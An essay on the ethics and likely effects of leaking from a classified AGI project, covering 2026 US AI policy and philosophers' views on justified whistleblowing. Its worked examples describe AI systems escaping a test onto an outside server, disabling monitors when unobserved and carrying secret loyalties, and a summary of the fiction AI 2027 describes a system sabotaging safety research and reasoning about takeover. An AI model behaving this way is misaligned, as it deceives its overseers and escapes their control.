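# Whether leaking from a classified AGI project would do more good than harm

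## What a classified AGI project is and how its secrets could come out

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system at least as good as the best humans at all cognitive tasks. In a classified AGI project, a state tries to build such a system under official secrecy law, either running the work itself or directing it inside companies. Its aim makes it an AGI project, so it would count as one from its first day, perhaps years before any system reached that level. Most of what its staff could reveal would concern the weaker systems built along the way.

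An unauthorized disclosure, or leak, is the release of classified information to someone not cleared to receive it, whatever the motive. A leak from an AGI project is hard to judge because it might both stop a reckless decision and give a dangerous technology to a rival state or criminal group. People who work on AI governance disagree about how likely a classified AGI project is, but several have drawn up detailed plans for one.

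### A state laboratory, or companies under secret direction

The usual model for a classified AGI project is the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime US programme that built the first atomic bombs. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a similar programme to acquire AGI. In February 2025 the US Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons 2026) cites both remarks as examples of a nuclear analogy that Gibbons thinks is misdirecting AI policy.

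*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes a possible central laboratory, without taking a view on whether it is likely or wise. The US government would bring AGI development into one project under its direct control. Technical teams would train and test the models, and a separate team would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each checkpoint. A board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, would approve or reject new training runs. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) proposes a more military project, with a new data center designed for security from the start, operations to disrupt rival projects abroad, and a chain of command like the one for nuclear weapons, so that no single person or group could use the system unchecked. Its goal is superintelligence, meaning AI significantly more capable than humans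 at all tasks, but such a project would reach AGI first.

The main argument for classifying an AGI project is that secrecy would help prevent theft. Harris and Harris interviewed more than 100 specialists and concluded that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI company. Much of their evidence comes from unnamed people, which makes it hard to check. Still, the worry is common enough that any government starting a project would probably share it.

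In the other form of project, existing companies would keep their names, offices and staff, while officials secretly decided what to train, who could use it and what to hold back. Harris and Harris leave open whether a government should nationalize the companies or put them on contract. Hastings-Woodhouse describes how a US president could reach much the same end through the Defense Production Act, which lets the president compel firms to accept national defense contracts and control how scarce materials and services are distributed. A president who used it to claim most of the available computing power would in effect ban large training runs outside the project, without owning any company. Lawyers dispute whether the Act could be used this way, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts.

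Whether a state laboratory or a company runs the project matters for leaks. In a state laboratory, everyone would hold a clearance and know that the work was secret. In a company, cleared staff might work beside uncleared colleagues, and the secret system might share most of its parts with a product on sale. The most important fact to hide might be that the company was taking orders from the state.

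### How far governments have gone

By December 2026 no government had publicly acknowledged a classified AGI project. That is weak evidence that none exists, since such a project would be kept secret. A data center on the scale that Harris and Harris propose, drawing about a gigawatt of power, would be hard to hide, though its purpose might be easier to hide. The United States has openly brought its security agencies closer to the AI companies but has not disclosed many of the terms.

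On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which directs officials to create a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", whom they choose together with the government. The order also calls for confidentiality, insider-risk and nondisclosure rules around that access, and it states that it does not authorize a licensing requirement.

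How voluntary the scheme is remains debatable. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats it as voluntary and warns of gaps if major developers stay out. It also notes that the same administration had required the AI company Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. A company that saw this happen to a competitor may not feel free to decline. The government can also apply pressure informally, as when the NSA reportedly asked two companies in December to pause their cryptography research.

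Officials finished the framework around the start of August. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but not open models, which anyone can download. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the companies at a White House meeting agreed to the framework and that the administration did not plan to publish it. Trump's order had made the benchmarking process and the threshold secret, but Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) pointed out at the time that the order had not made the framework secret.

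The nonprofit Protect Democracy then requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act, the US law on access to government records, and sued on September 1. The group's own account, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026), says it also sought the names of the participating companies and the framework's legal basis. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the government still declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The fullest description of the refusal is *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), from the little-known news site Bot Mutiny. It reports that on October 30 the Office of the National Cyber Director withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. One is the seven-page framework, which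 the office withheld under the national security exemption. Another is a draft executive order that bears on the legal authority for the scheme. The other 28 are messages to AI companies about which partners may see a model early.

Judging by those descriptions, the withheld pages contain rules, names and legal advice, which nobody could use to build an AI system. A government can therefore keep the public from learning how it governs AI even if it has no secret laboratory and the withheld material contains no technical secrets.

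In October Trump also created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that coordinates federal work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and it reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff, according to ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal AI task force* (2026). *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) lists the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission as joint head, but ABC News lists him as a member. The force's known task is to report within 120 days on the risks and opportunities of AI and on the federal government's responsibility. We can infer little from the name, because the federal government now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, which some experts call more aspirational than accurate, according to *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill,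 2026).

The Congressional Research Service notes that Trump also directed the security agencies in a June 5 memorandum to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. An amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) that month proposed classified and unclassified war games about how AGI might cause a national security crisis. Some of what an AGI project would need is already in place, including classified tests, early access for the state and an intelligence chief in a coordinating role, but none of this amounts to such a project.

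### How classification works

Classification is a set of rules about who may see what information. A clearance is the state's judgment, after a background check, that it can trust a person with secrets up to a certain level. To see a particular secret, the person must also have a need to know, which means that their job requires it. For the most sensitive work, officials add compartments, each with its own list of members, so two colleagues with the same clearance may be forbidden to discuss their work with each other.

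An AGI project would have good reason to use compartments, since a spy in one could steal only part of the project's secrets. But compartments also limit what an honest insider can know. Hastings-Woodhouse expects the technical teams who work directly with the models to be the first to see a new danger. An engineer on such a team might know that a system had failed a safety test but not know whether the leadership had read the result or already ordered a repair. Someone in the leader's office might know that a launch was going ahead but never learn of the failed test. Either could form a false picture in good faith. Compartments can also hide real wrongdoing from nearly everyone who would object to it.

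Official secrecy also makes leaking riskier. In 2024 OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, allegedly for leaking sensitive information, after he had criticized the company's security in an internal memo. Harris and Harris describe his case along with others from private labs, where one former researcher said managers were trying to crack down on staff they suspected of talking to the government. In a classified project, the government itself would keep the secrets, and anyone who leaked them would risk prison as well as their job.

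### Four routes out

Suppose an engineer learns that a project's managers hid the results of a failed safety test. The engineer could report this through an authorized channel, which is a lawful route for complaints about classified work. These channels include inspectors general, who investigate wrongdoing inside an agency, and legislative committees whose members are allowed to see the material. Reporting it this way isn't a leak, because the secret stays among people with clearance.

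Or the engineer could give a journalist a memo about the test, which would be a selective leak. The engineer chooses the document, and an editor can check it, ask the government for its side and leave out details that would help an attacker. If the engineer instead posted the whole archive of test records online, evidence of a cover-up would be mixed in with instructions for repeating the failure, and nobody could take any of it back.

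Espionage means passing secrets to a foreign power for that power's use. An engineer who sells a project's archive to a foreign intelligence service tells the public nothing, and the home government may not discover the loss for years. A leak to the press also informs foreign services, but it gives everyone else the same facts at the same time, including the officials who can repair the damage. Criminal law does not always follow this distinction. American prosecutors have used the Espionage Act of 1917 against people who gave documents to reporters, so a charge under the Act does not necessarily mean that someone spied for a foreign power.

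Whistleblowing is disclosure meant to expose wrongdoing or danger. It can happen through more than one of these routes, and it can be lawful or unlawful depending on the channel. A leak may be whistleblowing or an official's attempt to win a bureaucratic fight.

### What could come out

Six kinds of content matter most. The examples are invented.

| What comes out | An example |
|---|---|
| A decision | The project's director started a training run two days after the head of safety had advised against it in writing. |
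| A safety failure | During a test the system copied itself to an outside server, and managers left this out of their report to the legislature. |
| A power grab | A minister had engineers train the system to obey the minister in secret, even against its official rules. |
| A capability | The system can break into the control network of a typical power station without human help. |
| An algorithm | A two-page note explains a training method that cuts the necessary computing power by nine tenths. |
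| The weights | A set of drives holds a complete copy of the trained system. |

The decision and the power grab are governance information, which covers who decides, under what rules, what warnings they received and how they use the system. The minister's scheme would give the system a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve one person or group against its stated rules. Capability information describes what the system can do, but not how to reproduce it. Technical information is anything that helps someone build, steal or misuse the system. It includes algorithmic secrets, which are unpublished methods for building or training AI, some of them short enough to memorize. It also includes the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained system. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the system. A safety failure is harder to categorize. The fact that the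 system escaped a test and that managers concealed it is governance information, but a full account of how it escaped may be technical information, because it could show others how to reproduce the escape.

### More good than harm, compared with what?

The accountability value of a disclosure is the amount of good it can be expected to do by correcting or preventing wrongdoing or danger. A leak's marginal harm is the harm it adds to what would have happened anyway, given what rivals already know or would soon discover. Both depend on what the leak is compared with. A leak about a concealed safety test may look very good compared with silence, but less good compared with a complaint to an inspector general who would have acted, or with a shorter leak that left out the test records.

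Whether a leak does more good than harm also depends on whose good counts. A leak that ends a state's lead over a dangerous rival harms that state's citizens, but people in other countries may see the loss quite differently. Those people would also suffer if the system escaped control or was used in a coup, and they have no vote in the state that builds it. Counting only that state's citizens therefore leaves out many of the people at risk.

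The benefits and harms of a leak can arrive at different times. Exposing a reckless launch may do good within days. The harm from a leaked algorithm lasts until rivals would have found the method themselves, which could take months or years, and the effects of a successful seizure of power might never end. An assessment that covers too short a period will favor whichever effects come first. The question is whether a particular disclosure, by a particular route, would leave people inside and outside the state better off in expectation than the insider's best alternative, over a period long enough to include both the wrong it might prevent and the use others might make of what it revealed.

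## When breaking official secrecy can be morally justified

Leaking from a classified AGI project is illegal, but that does not settle whether it is morally wrong. Most philosophers who write about leaking hold that it is wrong unless something outweighs the reasons against it. They disagree about what those reasons are and how much an insider would have to discover before it was right to go to a newspaper.

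### Why a leak needs justifying

The philosopher Boot (2018), in *No Right to Classified Public Whistleblowing*, gives three reasons against leaking. The first is that staff often swear to keep secrets, and Boot argues, following Kant, that promising would collapse if people broke their word whenever it suited them. A promise to do evil, such as killing an innocent person, does not bind, but Boot thinks a promise to protect classified documents in a reasonably just state does not normally commit anyone to doing evil, so it binds. The second is that civil servants owe a duty to the democratic state, which they usually fulfill by obeying their superiors, because politicians can answer to voters only for policies that their staff carry out. The third is respect for the democratic allocation of power. Voters elect the people who decide what to keep secret, and a leaker takes over that decision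 without anyone's vote.

Boot finds leaking harder to defend than civil disobedience, partly because a leaker ends a project's secrecy immediately and alone. Protesters who block the gates of an AGI laboratory leave its secrecy in place and ask others to change the policy.

Delmas (2015), in *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing*, accepts only something like the third reason. She thinks the weight of a promise depends on what was promised, and that a duty to report abuse can override even a valid promise. Some philosophers reply that the duties of an office forbid the holder to weigh reasons at all, but Delmas thinks history gives us good grounds to distrust such obedience. She also rejects disloyalty as the explanation, because loyalty is a matter of motive, and an act done out of patriotism can be terrible while a disloyal person's act can be harmless.

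Delmas grants that a leak can get undercover agents killed, but she argues that this does not make every leak wrong, because a leaker can edit out their names. She also thinks governments exaggerate the harm leaks do. US officials said that the Pentagon Papers, the secret history of the Vietnam War that Daniel Ellsberg leaked in 1971, would endanger troops, but Delmas knows of no evidence that they did. Leaks do damage public trust, but she sees no reason to regret this when the government did not deserve that trust.

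Delmas calls the remaining wrong "political vigilantism": crossing the boundaries around state secrets to challenge how the state allocates or uses power. A whistleblower overrides a decision that citizens in a democracy have entrusted to someone else, but does not take over the work of the police, as ordinary vigilantes do, or undermine the institutions that protect the state, as spies do.

The disagreement between Boot and Delmas matters most when an AGI project runs inside a company. An engineer who joined to work on a commercial product, and later learned that the state was directing it, never chose to be a civil servant and may have signed the secrecy papers under pressure. Boot's reasoning implies that this engineer needs rather less justification for leaking than a career official in a state laboratory, while Delmas's implies that the engineer needs about as much, since both would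 be overriding the same public decision.

### What the leak must expose

Delmas thinks a leak can be right, other things being equal, if it meets three conditions. The state must be hiding serious wrongdoing, or a program or policy that the public ought to know about and debate. The leaker must have tried lawful routes first, unless there is reason to think they would be useless. And the leaker must take serious precautions against harm, for instance by editing the documents and choosing carefully who receives them. Boot's conditions are similar, but he ranks them. If the information is not of fundamental public interest, no amount of care can justify leaking it. If the information is of fundamental public interest but the leaker skipped the lawful routes or was careless, Boot would let a court reduce the sentence instead of dropping the punishment.

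The political scientist Rahul Sagar sets stricter conditions in his book *Secrets and Leaks* (2013), as listed in *Politics*, a short profile (Noden, 2016). The disclosure must concern an abuse of public authority, rest on clear and convincing evidence, and pose no disproportionate threat to public safety. The leaker must also use "the least drastic means" of drawing attention to the abuse and come forward by name.

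Suppose the head of an AGI project orders the launch of a system that the project's own experts think has a one-in-twenty chance of escaping control. The head has the legal authority to give the order and has broken no rule. Is the order still wrongdoing?

Sagar's conditions probably would not justify a leak about a reckless but lawful AGI launch, because they require the leak to reveal wrongdoing. In *Live and Let Leak*, the journalist Shafer applied them to Edward Snowden, the contractor who in 2013 gave reporters documents on mass surveillance by the NSA. The president, the responsible members of Congress and a special court had all approved the surveillance. Shafer found it repugnant but concluded that it was not wrongdoing in Sagar's sense, which he took as a sign that the conditions are too restrictive. One could argue that gambling with millions of lives without telling anyone is an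 abuse of authority even if it is legal, and Sagar's wording leaves some room for that. But if the test depends on broken rules, it works badly in a field this new, where legislators may not yet have prohibited reckless launches.

Boot covers such cases by recognizing two kinds of wrongdoing. Corruption, human rights violations and abuse of power are wrong in substance. Secretly carrying out a policy of great magnitude that reasonable people might oppose is wrong in procedure, because it makes public debate impossible. The one-in-twenty launch fits the second kind well. It also fits Delmas's wider category, since she says explicitly that the public's ignorance of a hidden policy can be objectionable even if the policy is legal and not wrong in itself.

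The wider category is a problem because it may cover nearly everything an AGI project does. Bellaby (2017), in *The ethics of whistleblowing*, objects that Delmas gives no way to tell what citizens need to know from what the state may properly keep secret, so her view leads toward full transparency. A government would add that voters elected it to make this judgment. Delmas answers that past leakers reacted to gaps in public knowledge that hardly anyone disputes. Her answer is reassuring about past leaks, but informed people disagree a great deal about the risks of AGI, and an insider could sincerely mistake a minority opinion for an obvious scandal.

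I think the category still holds if we apply it to policies but not to operational details. Citizens have a strong claim to know that their government will accept a one-in-twenty chance of losing control. They have a much weaker claim to know the launch date, and none that I can see to know the training method. Their claim also depends on what they have already debated. If a legislature has openly voted to accept risks of that size, the government isn't hiding that policy from the public, even if most of the project stays secret.

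A vote to approve a project may not cover what the project later becomes, though. The political philosopher Walzer, in *Just and Unjust Leaks*, describes military operations that Congress debated and approved but that turned into different operations in the field. Because the operations are secret, citizens don't know that nobody authorized the changes. An AGI project could change in the same way, for example from defensive research into a plan to disable other countries' computer networks.

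Bellaby starts instead from a duty to prevent harm to others. He argues that an intelligence agency loses its claim to secrecy when it causes such harm, because only protecting people justified its powers. An insider may then act in the agency's place, and sometimes must. Senior staff have a stronger duty because they can see and do more. The threat of severe retaliation can make acting optional, unless the harm is extreme. On this view, people who knew about the CIA's torture of prisoners after 2001 and kept quiet share the blame for it.

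Bellaby's approach has an advantage for AGI because it does not depend on who the victims are. The prisoners in his example were foreigners, as many victims of an AGI project could be, and a theory built on democratic deliberation has more difficulty explaining why an insider should care about them. But Bellaby's main examples are of harm already under way. A dangerous launch hurts no one until it goes wrong, so his argument covers it only if exposing people to a grave risk counts as harming them. I think it does, but the case for leaking then depends on how large the risk is, which experts are likely to dispute.

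### Harm that nobody can undo

All of these authors require a leaker to limit the damage, and Boot and Delmas mostly have in mind damage that editing can prevent. For example, a newspaper can black out an agent's name. Delmas trusts such precautions enough to put the risks of a misguided leak at "next to null" when leakers follow her conditions properly.

Editors can't be relied on to vet technical information, because one who knows what an agent's name looks like may not recognize the sentence in a safety memo that tells a rival laboratory how to train a better system. Even a careful article can give away more than it states. Boot recalls that in the Second World War a naval officer, Morton Seligman, leaked decoded Japanese messages to a reporter, and the *Chicago Tribune* then published what the US Navy knew of Japan's battle plans. The article never mentioned that the Americans had broken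 the Japanese code. Readers in Tokyo could have inferred it from how much the Navy knew, though apparently nobody did.

A leaker might take all the serious precautions Delmas requires and still publish something that should never have come out. Sagar's condition about public safety sets a limit, because a disproportionate threat rules out the leak however careful the leaker was. Boot, read literally, is stricter, since he tells leakers to withhold any information that may harm national security. But he treats failure to do so as a reason for a heavier sentence, not as an absolute bar to leaking. Similarly, Delmas says that Chelsea Manning, the soldier who in 2010 gave WikiLeaks a huge archive of military and diplomatic documents, should have edited the cables, but that this failure does not necessarily undermine the case for the leak. For an AGI project, the limit has to be absolute in at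 least one case. If an insider can expose a reckless launch only by publishing the system's weights, the leak is ruled out because it would create much of the danger it was meant to prevent.

The history of exaggerated warnings does not remove the problem. Shafer mentions a judge who in 1979 predicted irreparable harm if a magazine printed a design for a hydrogen bomb. Another publication printed similar information, and the harm never came. But Sagar (2013) points out in *Creaky Leviathan* that secrecy often prevents a full accounting of the harm leaks do, so a lack of publicly known damage is weaker evidence that a leak was harmless than it may seem. False alarms about documents are also poor evidence about the harm that stolen model weights could do.

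The irreversibility of a leak is a reason for an insider in doubt to keep quiet only if silence is safer. It may not be, because a system that escapes control can't be called back either. When both mistakes could be permanent, the insider has most reason to look for a disclosure that could stop the launch and would do little damage if it turned out to be unnecessary. When the balance of benefit and harm is unclear, Bellaby favors the audience least likely to cause harm, partly because every extra person who holds a secret might expose it through incompetence, bribery or blackmail. For the engineer, that usually means choosing a cleared legislator over a newspaper, and a newspaper over the open internet.

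Boot normally wants leakers to exhaust quieter routes first, but makes an exception for an imminent risk to people's lives, health or safety, which would cover a launch planned for the next morning. Delmas excuses Snowden from complaining internally because four NSA colleagues who had done so before him were harassed, and one was prosecuted. Whether an AGI project's authorized channels would work any better is a factual question, and the answer could differ by country.

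### When the project escapes democratic control

The presumption against leaking weakens as the authority keeping the secret becomes less legitimate. Boot assumes a reasonably just democracy in which grave injustices still sometimes happen. Delmas treats legitimacy as a matter of degree, so people owe a good deal of respect to a democracy's secrets but little or none to a tyranny's.

In the earlier example, a minister has engineers train a system to secretly obey the minister. Boot's reasons against leaking mostly support it in this case. No voter or legislature gave anyone the power to create a secret loyalty, so the minister, rather than an engineer who reveals it, has taken a decision away from the people entitled to make it. The engineer's role is ultimately to serve the constitutional state, which the minister is betraying. Nobody can reasonably read an oath of secrecy as a promise to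 help with a coup. Even Sagar's narrow category covers this case, because it is a clear abuse of public authority.

Most real cases would be less clear. A project might brief a legislative committee late, leave out awkward details, or give its director powers that the law only vaguely allows. Each of these weakens the presumption somewhat, but an insider who treated every late briefing as the start of a coup would leak far too often. The US framework for testing AI models before release is an even milder case. Citizens know it exists but not what it says, so they can debate whether to have such a scheme but can hardly judge this one. Delmas's condition arguably covers this case, and Boot's might if the framework turned out to govern decisions of great magnitude.

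The presumption against leaking nearly disappears in an authoritarian state, but people inside such a state's AGI project still may not leak whatever they like. Delmas's account of why leaking is wrong seems to me incomplete here. Someone who put a dictatorship's model weights on the internet would defy no democratic decision but might still do something terrible, because criminals anywhere could then run the system. Although illegitimate rulers have no claim to secrecy, other people still have a claim not to be harmed by a leak, so the rule about minimizing harm applies with the same force under every kind of government.

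### Names, motives and punishment

Sagar wants leakers to give their names so that the public can examine their motives. A source who claims to be protecting everyone may be acting for a political party or a rival agency, or out of a grudge. His chapter *Should We Rely on Whistleblowers?* concedes that few will come forward, because managers and colleagues can retaliate. According to the New Statesman (2013), he allows an exception when a leak reveals "gross wrongdoing", such as the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib. Walzer also wants whistleblowers to act openly. Going public resembles resigning on principle, because the insider loses access to further secrets, while a concealed leaker can go on leaking for years.

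Delmas defends anonymity. Openness helps protesters show that they are sincere and addressing the public, but people who leak to the public are already addressing it, and being identified does them enormous personal harm. The burglars who exposed the FBI's spying on dissidents hid their identities for 40 years. In *A Justification of Whistleblowing*, Kumar and Santoro reply to Sagar that if fear leaves an insider to choose between silence and an anonymous leak, the leak is better, provided that it serves the public interest and is backed by proper evidence. They still think that intent matters, and a leak passes their test of intent if the leakers expect to suffer more harm than the advantage they expect to gain. However, the public can't apply this test to someone it can't identify.

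How much a leaker's name matters depends on what the leaker is asking people to believe. If a document shows a minister ordering a secret loyalty, and experts can confirm that the document is genuine, the leaker's grudges don't matter. If the leaker claims that a system is too dangerous to launch, the public has to decide whether to trust the leaker's judgment, and it would help to know whether the leaker was denied a promotion or owns shares in a competitor. A journalist who knows the source's identity can check some of this without publishing the name. In a small compartment, anonymity may not last long because only a handful of people will have seen the document.

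Sagar thinks that even leakers who meet all his conditions would be breaking a law that should stay in force, because no single official can be certain which disclosures will serve the public. If the law condoned leaks, officials and journalists would privately decide which secrets are legitimate, which Sagar calls a violation of "the democratic ideal", according to the Claremont Review of Books. Manosevitz writes in *Secrets and Leaks*, a review in a CIA journal, that Sagar also warns against giving leakers more protection, because they are badly placed to judge what should come out.

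Boot and Walzer also want to keep the prohibition, but would soften it. Boot proposes a defense in which leakers admit the crime but argue that it was justified, much as people do when they plead self-defense. Walzer thinks leakers must face some punishment, because fear makes people think hard before they act, but that it should be milder the more dangerous or brutal the exposed operation was. Delmas wants courts to hear a defense based on the public's right to know. A law against leaking is easier to justify for AGI than for most secrets, since one mistaken leak could do so much damage. But the threat of prison also deters conscientious people, perhaps more than reckless ones, and Boot's defense seems a reasonable way to limit that without encouraging everyone to leak in the hope of being acquitted.

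Walzer adds that nobody can settle the morality of a leak in advance. A whistleblower takes a moral risk, and fellow citizens decide afterward whether they should have known about the operation and would have rejected it. This fits the Pentagon Papers, which Americans have had decades to think about, better than it fits AGI. If a leak stops a dangerous launch, nobody will see the disaster it prevented, and the government can keep saying that the system was safe. If an insider stays silent and the worst happens, there may be no free citizens left to judge that decision.

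### An overruled objection and a lost argument

Suppose a safety engineer finds that a system behaves well when it detects monitoring but tries to disable its monitors when it detects none. A separate team replicates the result. The director reads both reports, accepts their findings, and orders the launch anyway because a rival state is close behind. The order is within the director's legal powers, and the legislative committee with security clearance doesn't know about the reports.

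All of these writers would send the engineer to the committee first, if there is time. If the committee does nothing, Delmas would allow a leak because the government is hiding a policy of accepting a grave risk. Boot would also allow it, classing the concealment as procedural wrongdoing. Bellaby would probably go further and say that the engineer has a duty to speak, and that the director's deputy has a stronger one. Walzer would tell the engineer to leak openly and expect some punishment, and would leave the verdict to the citizens. Sagar is the most likely to object. The engineer may have a case if the director deceived the committee, since that is an abuse of authority. But if the committee heard everything and approved, the decision was lawful and authorized, and Sagar's first condition fails.

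None of them would let the engineer publish the test records. The public needs to know that the project's own experts found a serious danger, that a second team confirmed it and that the director went ahead, but not how the system disabled its monitors.

Sagar also worries that insiders rarely know enough. Compartments might hide from the engineer a repair that the director has already ordered. Kumar and Santoro object that by this standard nobody could ever be in a position to leak. They instead ask that leakers have adequate evidence for what they disclose. The engineer may be unable to prove that the system is too dangerous to launch, but can prove that the director accepted the reports and launched it anyway. Going to the committee also gives someone with wider access a chance to point out any repair the engineer didn't know about.

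In another case, an analyst on the same project thinks it is moving too fast. The legislature debated the schedule in public and voted for it. The committee has read the safety reports. The analyst's objection was heard fairly and rejected.

By Delmas's standard, a leak here would fill no gap in public knowledge. It would fail Boot's first test because the analyst has nothing of fundamental public interest to reveal, and careful editing can't change that. Sagar would see no abuse to expose. Walzer thinks conscience may justify refusing to serve in the military but not decisions that affect large numbers of other people, so the analyst may resign and campaign against the project like any other citizen, but not leak.

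Bellaby's answer is the least certain. An analyst convinced that the schedule will probably kill millions of people could argue that preventing harm requires a leak, whatever the legislature decided. Bellaby would reply that the complaint should stay internal when the calculation is this unclear, but a sufficiently confident analyst won't think it unclear. Delmas and Boot ask whether the public has had the chance to decide, which is easier to answer honestly. If the vote on the schedule had been secret, they might well allow the analyst to reveal that the policy existed. Their reason would be the secrecy, so the same would apply to a colleague who thought the schedule was exactly right.

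## What exposing a project could achieve

An insider can be fully justified in leaking and still achieve nothing. The safety engineer in the earlier example might give a newspaper both reports on the system that disables its monitors, but officials might call the reports forgeries, or the legislature might open hearings a month after the launch. A disclosure can correct a wrong only if people believe it and it reaches someone with the power to act, who then acts in time and in a way that makes things better.

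A leak produces accountability only if all four of these steps succeed. Suppose the engineer thinks each step has a 70% chance of succeeding if the earlier ones do. The chance that all four succeed is then 0.7⁴, or about 24%. If the launch has a 5% chance of ending in an escape, and a successful leak would stop the launch, then leaking lowers the risk of an escape to about 3.8%. If an escape would kill a million people, leaking saves about 12,000 lives in expectation.

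This sum overstates the value of a leak in two ways. Someone else might have corrected the wrong anyway, in which case only the difference the leak made should count. A failed leak can also leave things worse than silence would have, for example by prompting the director to launch sooner.

### Safety decisions in the hands of a few dozen people

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads a forecasting group, argues in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* that nobody should build AGI in secret. He estimates that AI companies typically have a new capability for three to nine months before the public hears about it. He expects the leaders of an AGI project to wait longer because they will fear a public backlash, competitors racing harder, and the government shutting them down. He also expects them to use the system to automate their own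 research in the meantime, making it more powerful while it is still hidden.

Only a few dozen people would then be responsible for working out whether the system was aligned, meaning that it had the goals and limits its builders intended. An equally small group of executives and White House officials would read their reports and decide which worries to take seriously and which remedies cost too much. Kokotajlo recalls that some Manhattan Project physicists feared the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere, did some calculations, and concluded that it was safe. He expects an AGI project to have arguments with similar stakes, but based on less calculation and more speculation. Officials would hesitate to consult outside experts because any of them might leak.

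Any small group makes mistakes, but Kokotajlo is most worried about mistakes that the AI system helps to conceal. Developers have a good chance of fixing a flaw that the system doesn't hide, but a single hidden flaw could be catastrophic if the system is more capable than its overseers and has wide access to their computers. He thinks the most likely result of secret training is a superhuman system whose builders wrongly believe it is aligned. If they did align it, the few people in control would have unprecedented power. They might be tempted to keep that power, perhaps to avoid trial for reckless decisions they made along the way.

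In his view secrecy buys little in return. He used to think that announcing AGI milestones would make rivals race harder, but now believes they will race about as hard as they can anyway. He also expects the Chinese government to learn of an American project whether or not the American public does. The Manhattan Project hid from Congress, partly for fear of losing its funding, while Soviet spies kept Stalin informed. (A few congressional leaders were let in on the secret in 1944, but most of the members who voted for the money had no idea what it was for.)

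I find this convincing about whom secrecy keeps out, but less convincing about how rivals would behave. A government that only suspects it is behind might spend much more once a leak confirms it. Kokotajlo says he isn't confident of his conclusions, and he accepts that openness would let some bad actors learn some things sooner.

His argument is also for permanent openness, which a leak can't provide. He wants projects to publish their best systems' test scores and a safety case, a document explaining why the developers think they are not endangering the public. He would also give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to the systems. He estimates that this would bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to the problem. If someone leaked the safety case, outsiders could check its reasoning, but they still couldn't run new tests on the system. Within a few months, the project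 might have replaced the system the document describes.

Reckless decisions are easier to correct through a leak than technical failures are. A dated warning and a signed launch order prove what the director knew, and the director's superiors can cancel the order. If the leak concerns a failed safety test, the project can reply that its engineers have since fixed the fault, and outsiders cannot tell whether that is true. A leak about a failed test therefore helps mainly if it persuades someone in authority to give independent experts access to the project.

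### When the president already knows

Kokotajlo also explains why a leak might fail to persuade anyone in authority. The heads of an AGI project have good reason to involve the president early, and can do so by asking for help keeping a dangerous technology out of Chinese hands. A president who has been kept in the dark might react to a leak by shutting the project down, but one who has been helping to run it will see the leaker as a traitor and can use the White House to suppress or discredit the story. Kokotajlo doubts that any other part of the US government could stop the project without the president's approval.

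That may be too pessimistic. Congress can refuse to fund a project, although a company with its own revenue might carry on anyway. Courts can rule against an illegal program if someone with the right to sue brings a case. Staff can refuse to work, which is a serious threat until AI systems do most of the work. But each of these takes time, and the president can resist all of them. A leak has much better prospects if it shows that the project misled the president too. If the director had told the president that every test went well, the engineer's two reports might matter more in the White House than anywhere else.

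Officials who want to discredit a leak can call the documents fake, outdated or incomplete, or say that the source has a grudge. AI companies have also spent years advertising how powerful their products are, so people may mistake a real warning for more advertising. But documents are harder to dismiss than one person's word, and officials sometimes authenticate them by accident. For example, a government that prosecutes someone for revealing its secrets will find it hard to claim that the documents are forged.

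Even people who believe a warning may not care. When AI insiders gave a series of public warnings in February 2026, people in business and technology talked about little else, but the subject got almost no attention in the White House or Congress, according to Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026). Less than four months later, Trump signed the executive order on testing advanced models. No evidence shows that the warnings led to the order, but the sequence suggests that official indifference can end quickly.

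A leak could also make the state more reckless. Officials who expect the legislature to stop a project may rush to finish it first. They may also divide the work into smaller compartments, leaving even fewer people able to spot a mistake and worsening the problem that worries Kokotajlo. This is most likely when a leak is embarrassing enough to alarm the project's leaders but not serious enough to make anyone restrain them.

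### The leak in *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo and several co-authors included a leak in *AI 2027*, their detailed fictional account of AGI development, published in 2025. They chose every outcome, so the story is not evidence of what a real leak would do, but it illustrates how a leak could succeed at almost every step and still fail.

In the story, an American company called OpenBrain depends on a secret AI system, Agent-4, for most of its research. In September 2027, Agent-3, an older system that monitors Agent-4, finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves their performance on some safety research, which suggests that Agent-4 has been doing that work badly on purpose. Probes of Agent-4's internal activity also pick up signs of reasoning about deception and AI takeover, sometimes during unrelated tasks. The human safety team circulates a memo on the findings and asks the company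 to shelve Agent-4. The company's leaders are interested, but the evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese competitor is only two months behind.

In October a whistleblower leaks the memo to the *New York Times*. The public already distrusts AI, and the story causes a huge backlash, which Chinese and Russian propaganda bots amplify. Congress subpoenas officials, executives and members of the safety team. European leaders hold summits to demand a pause. The White House, already nervous, sets up a committee of company and government representatives to oversee OpenBrain, and the worried researchers get to present their case to it.

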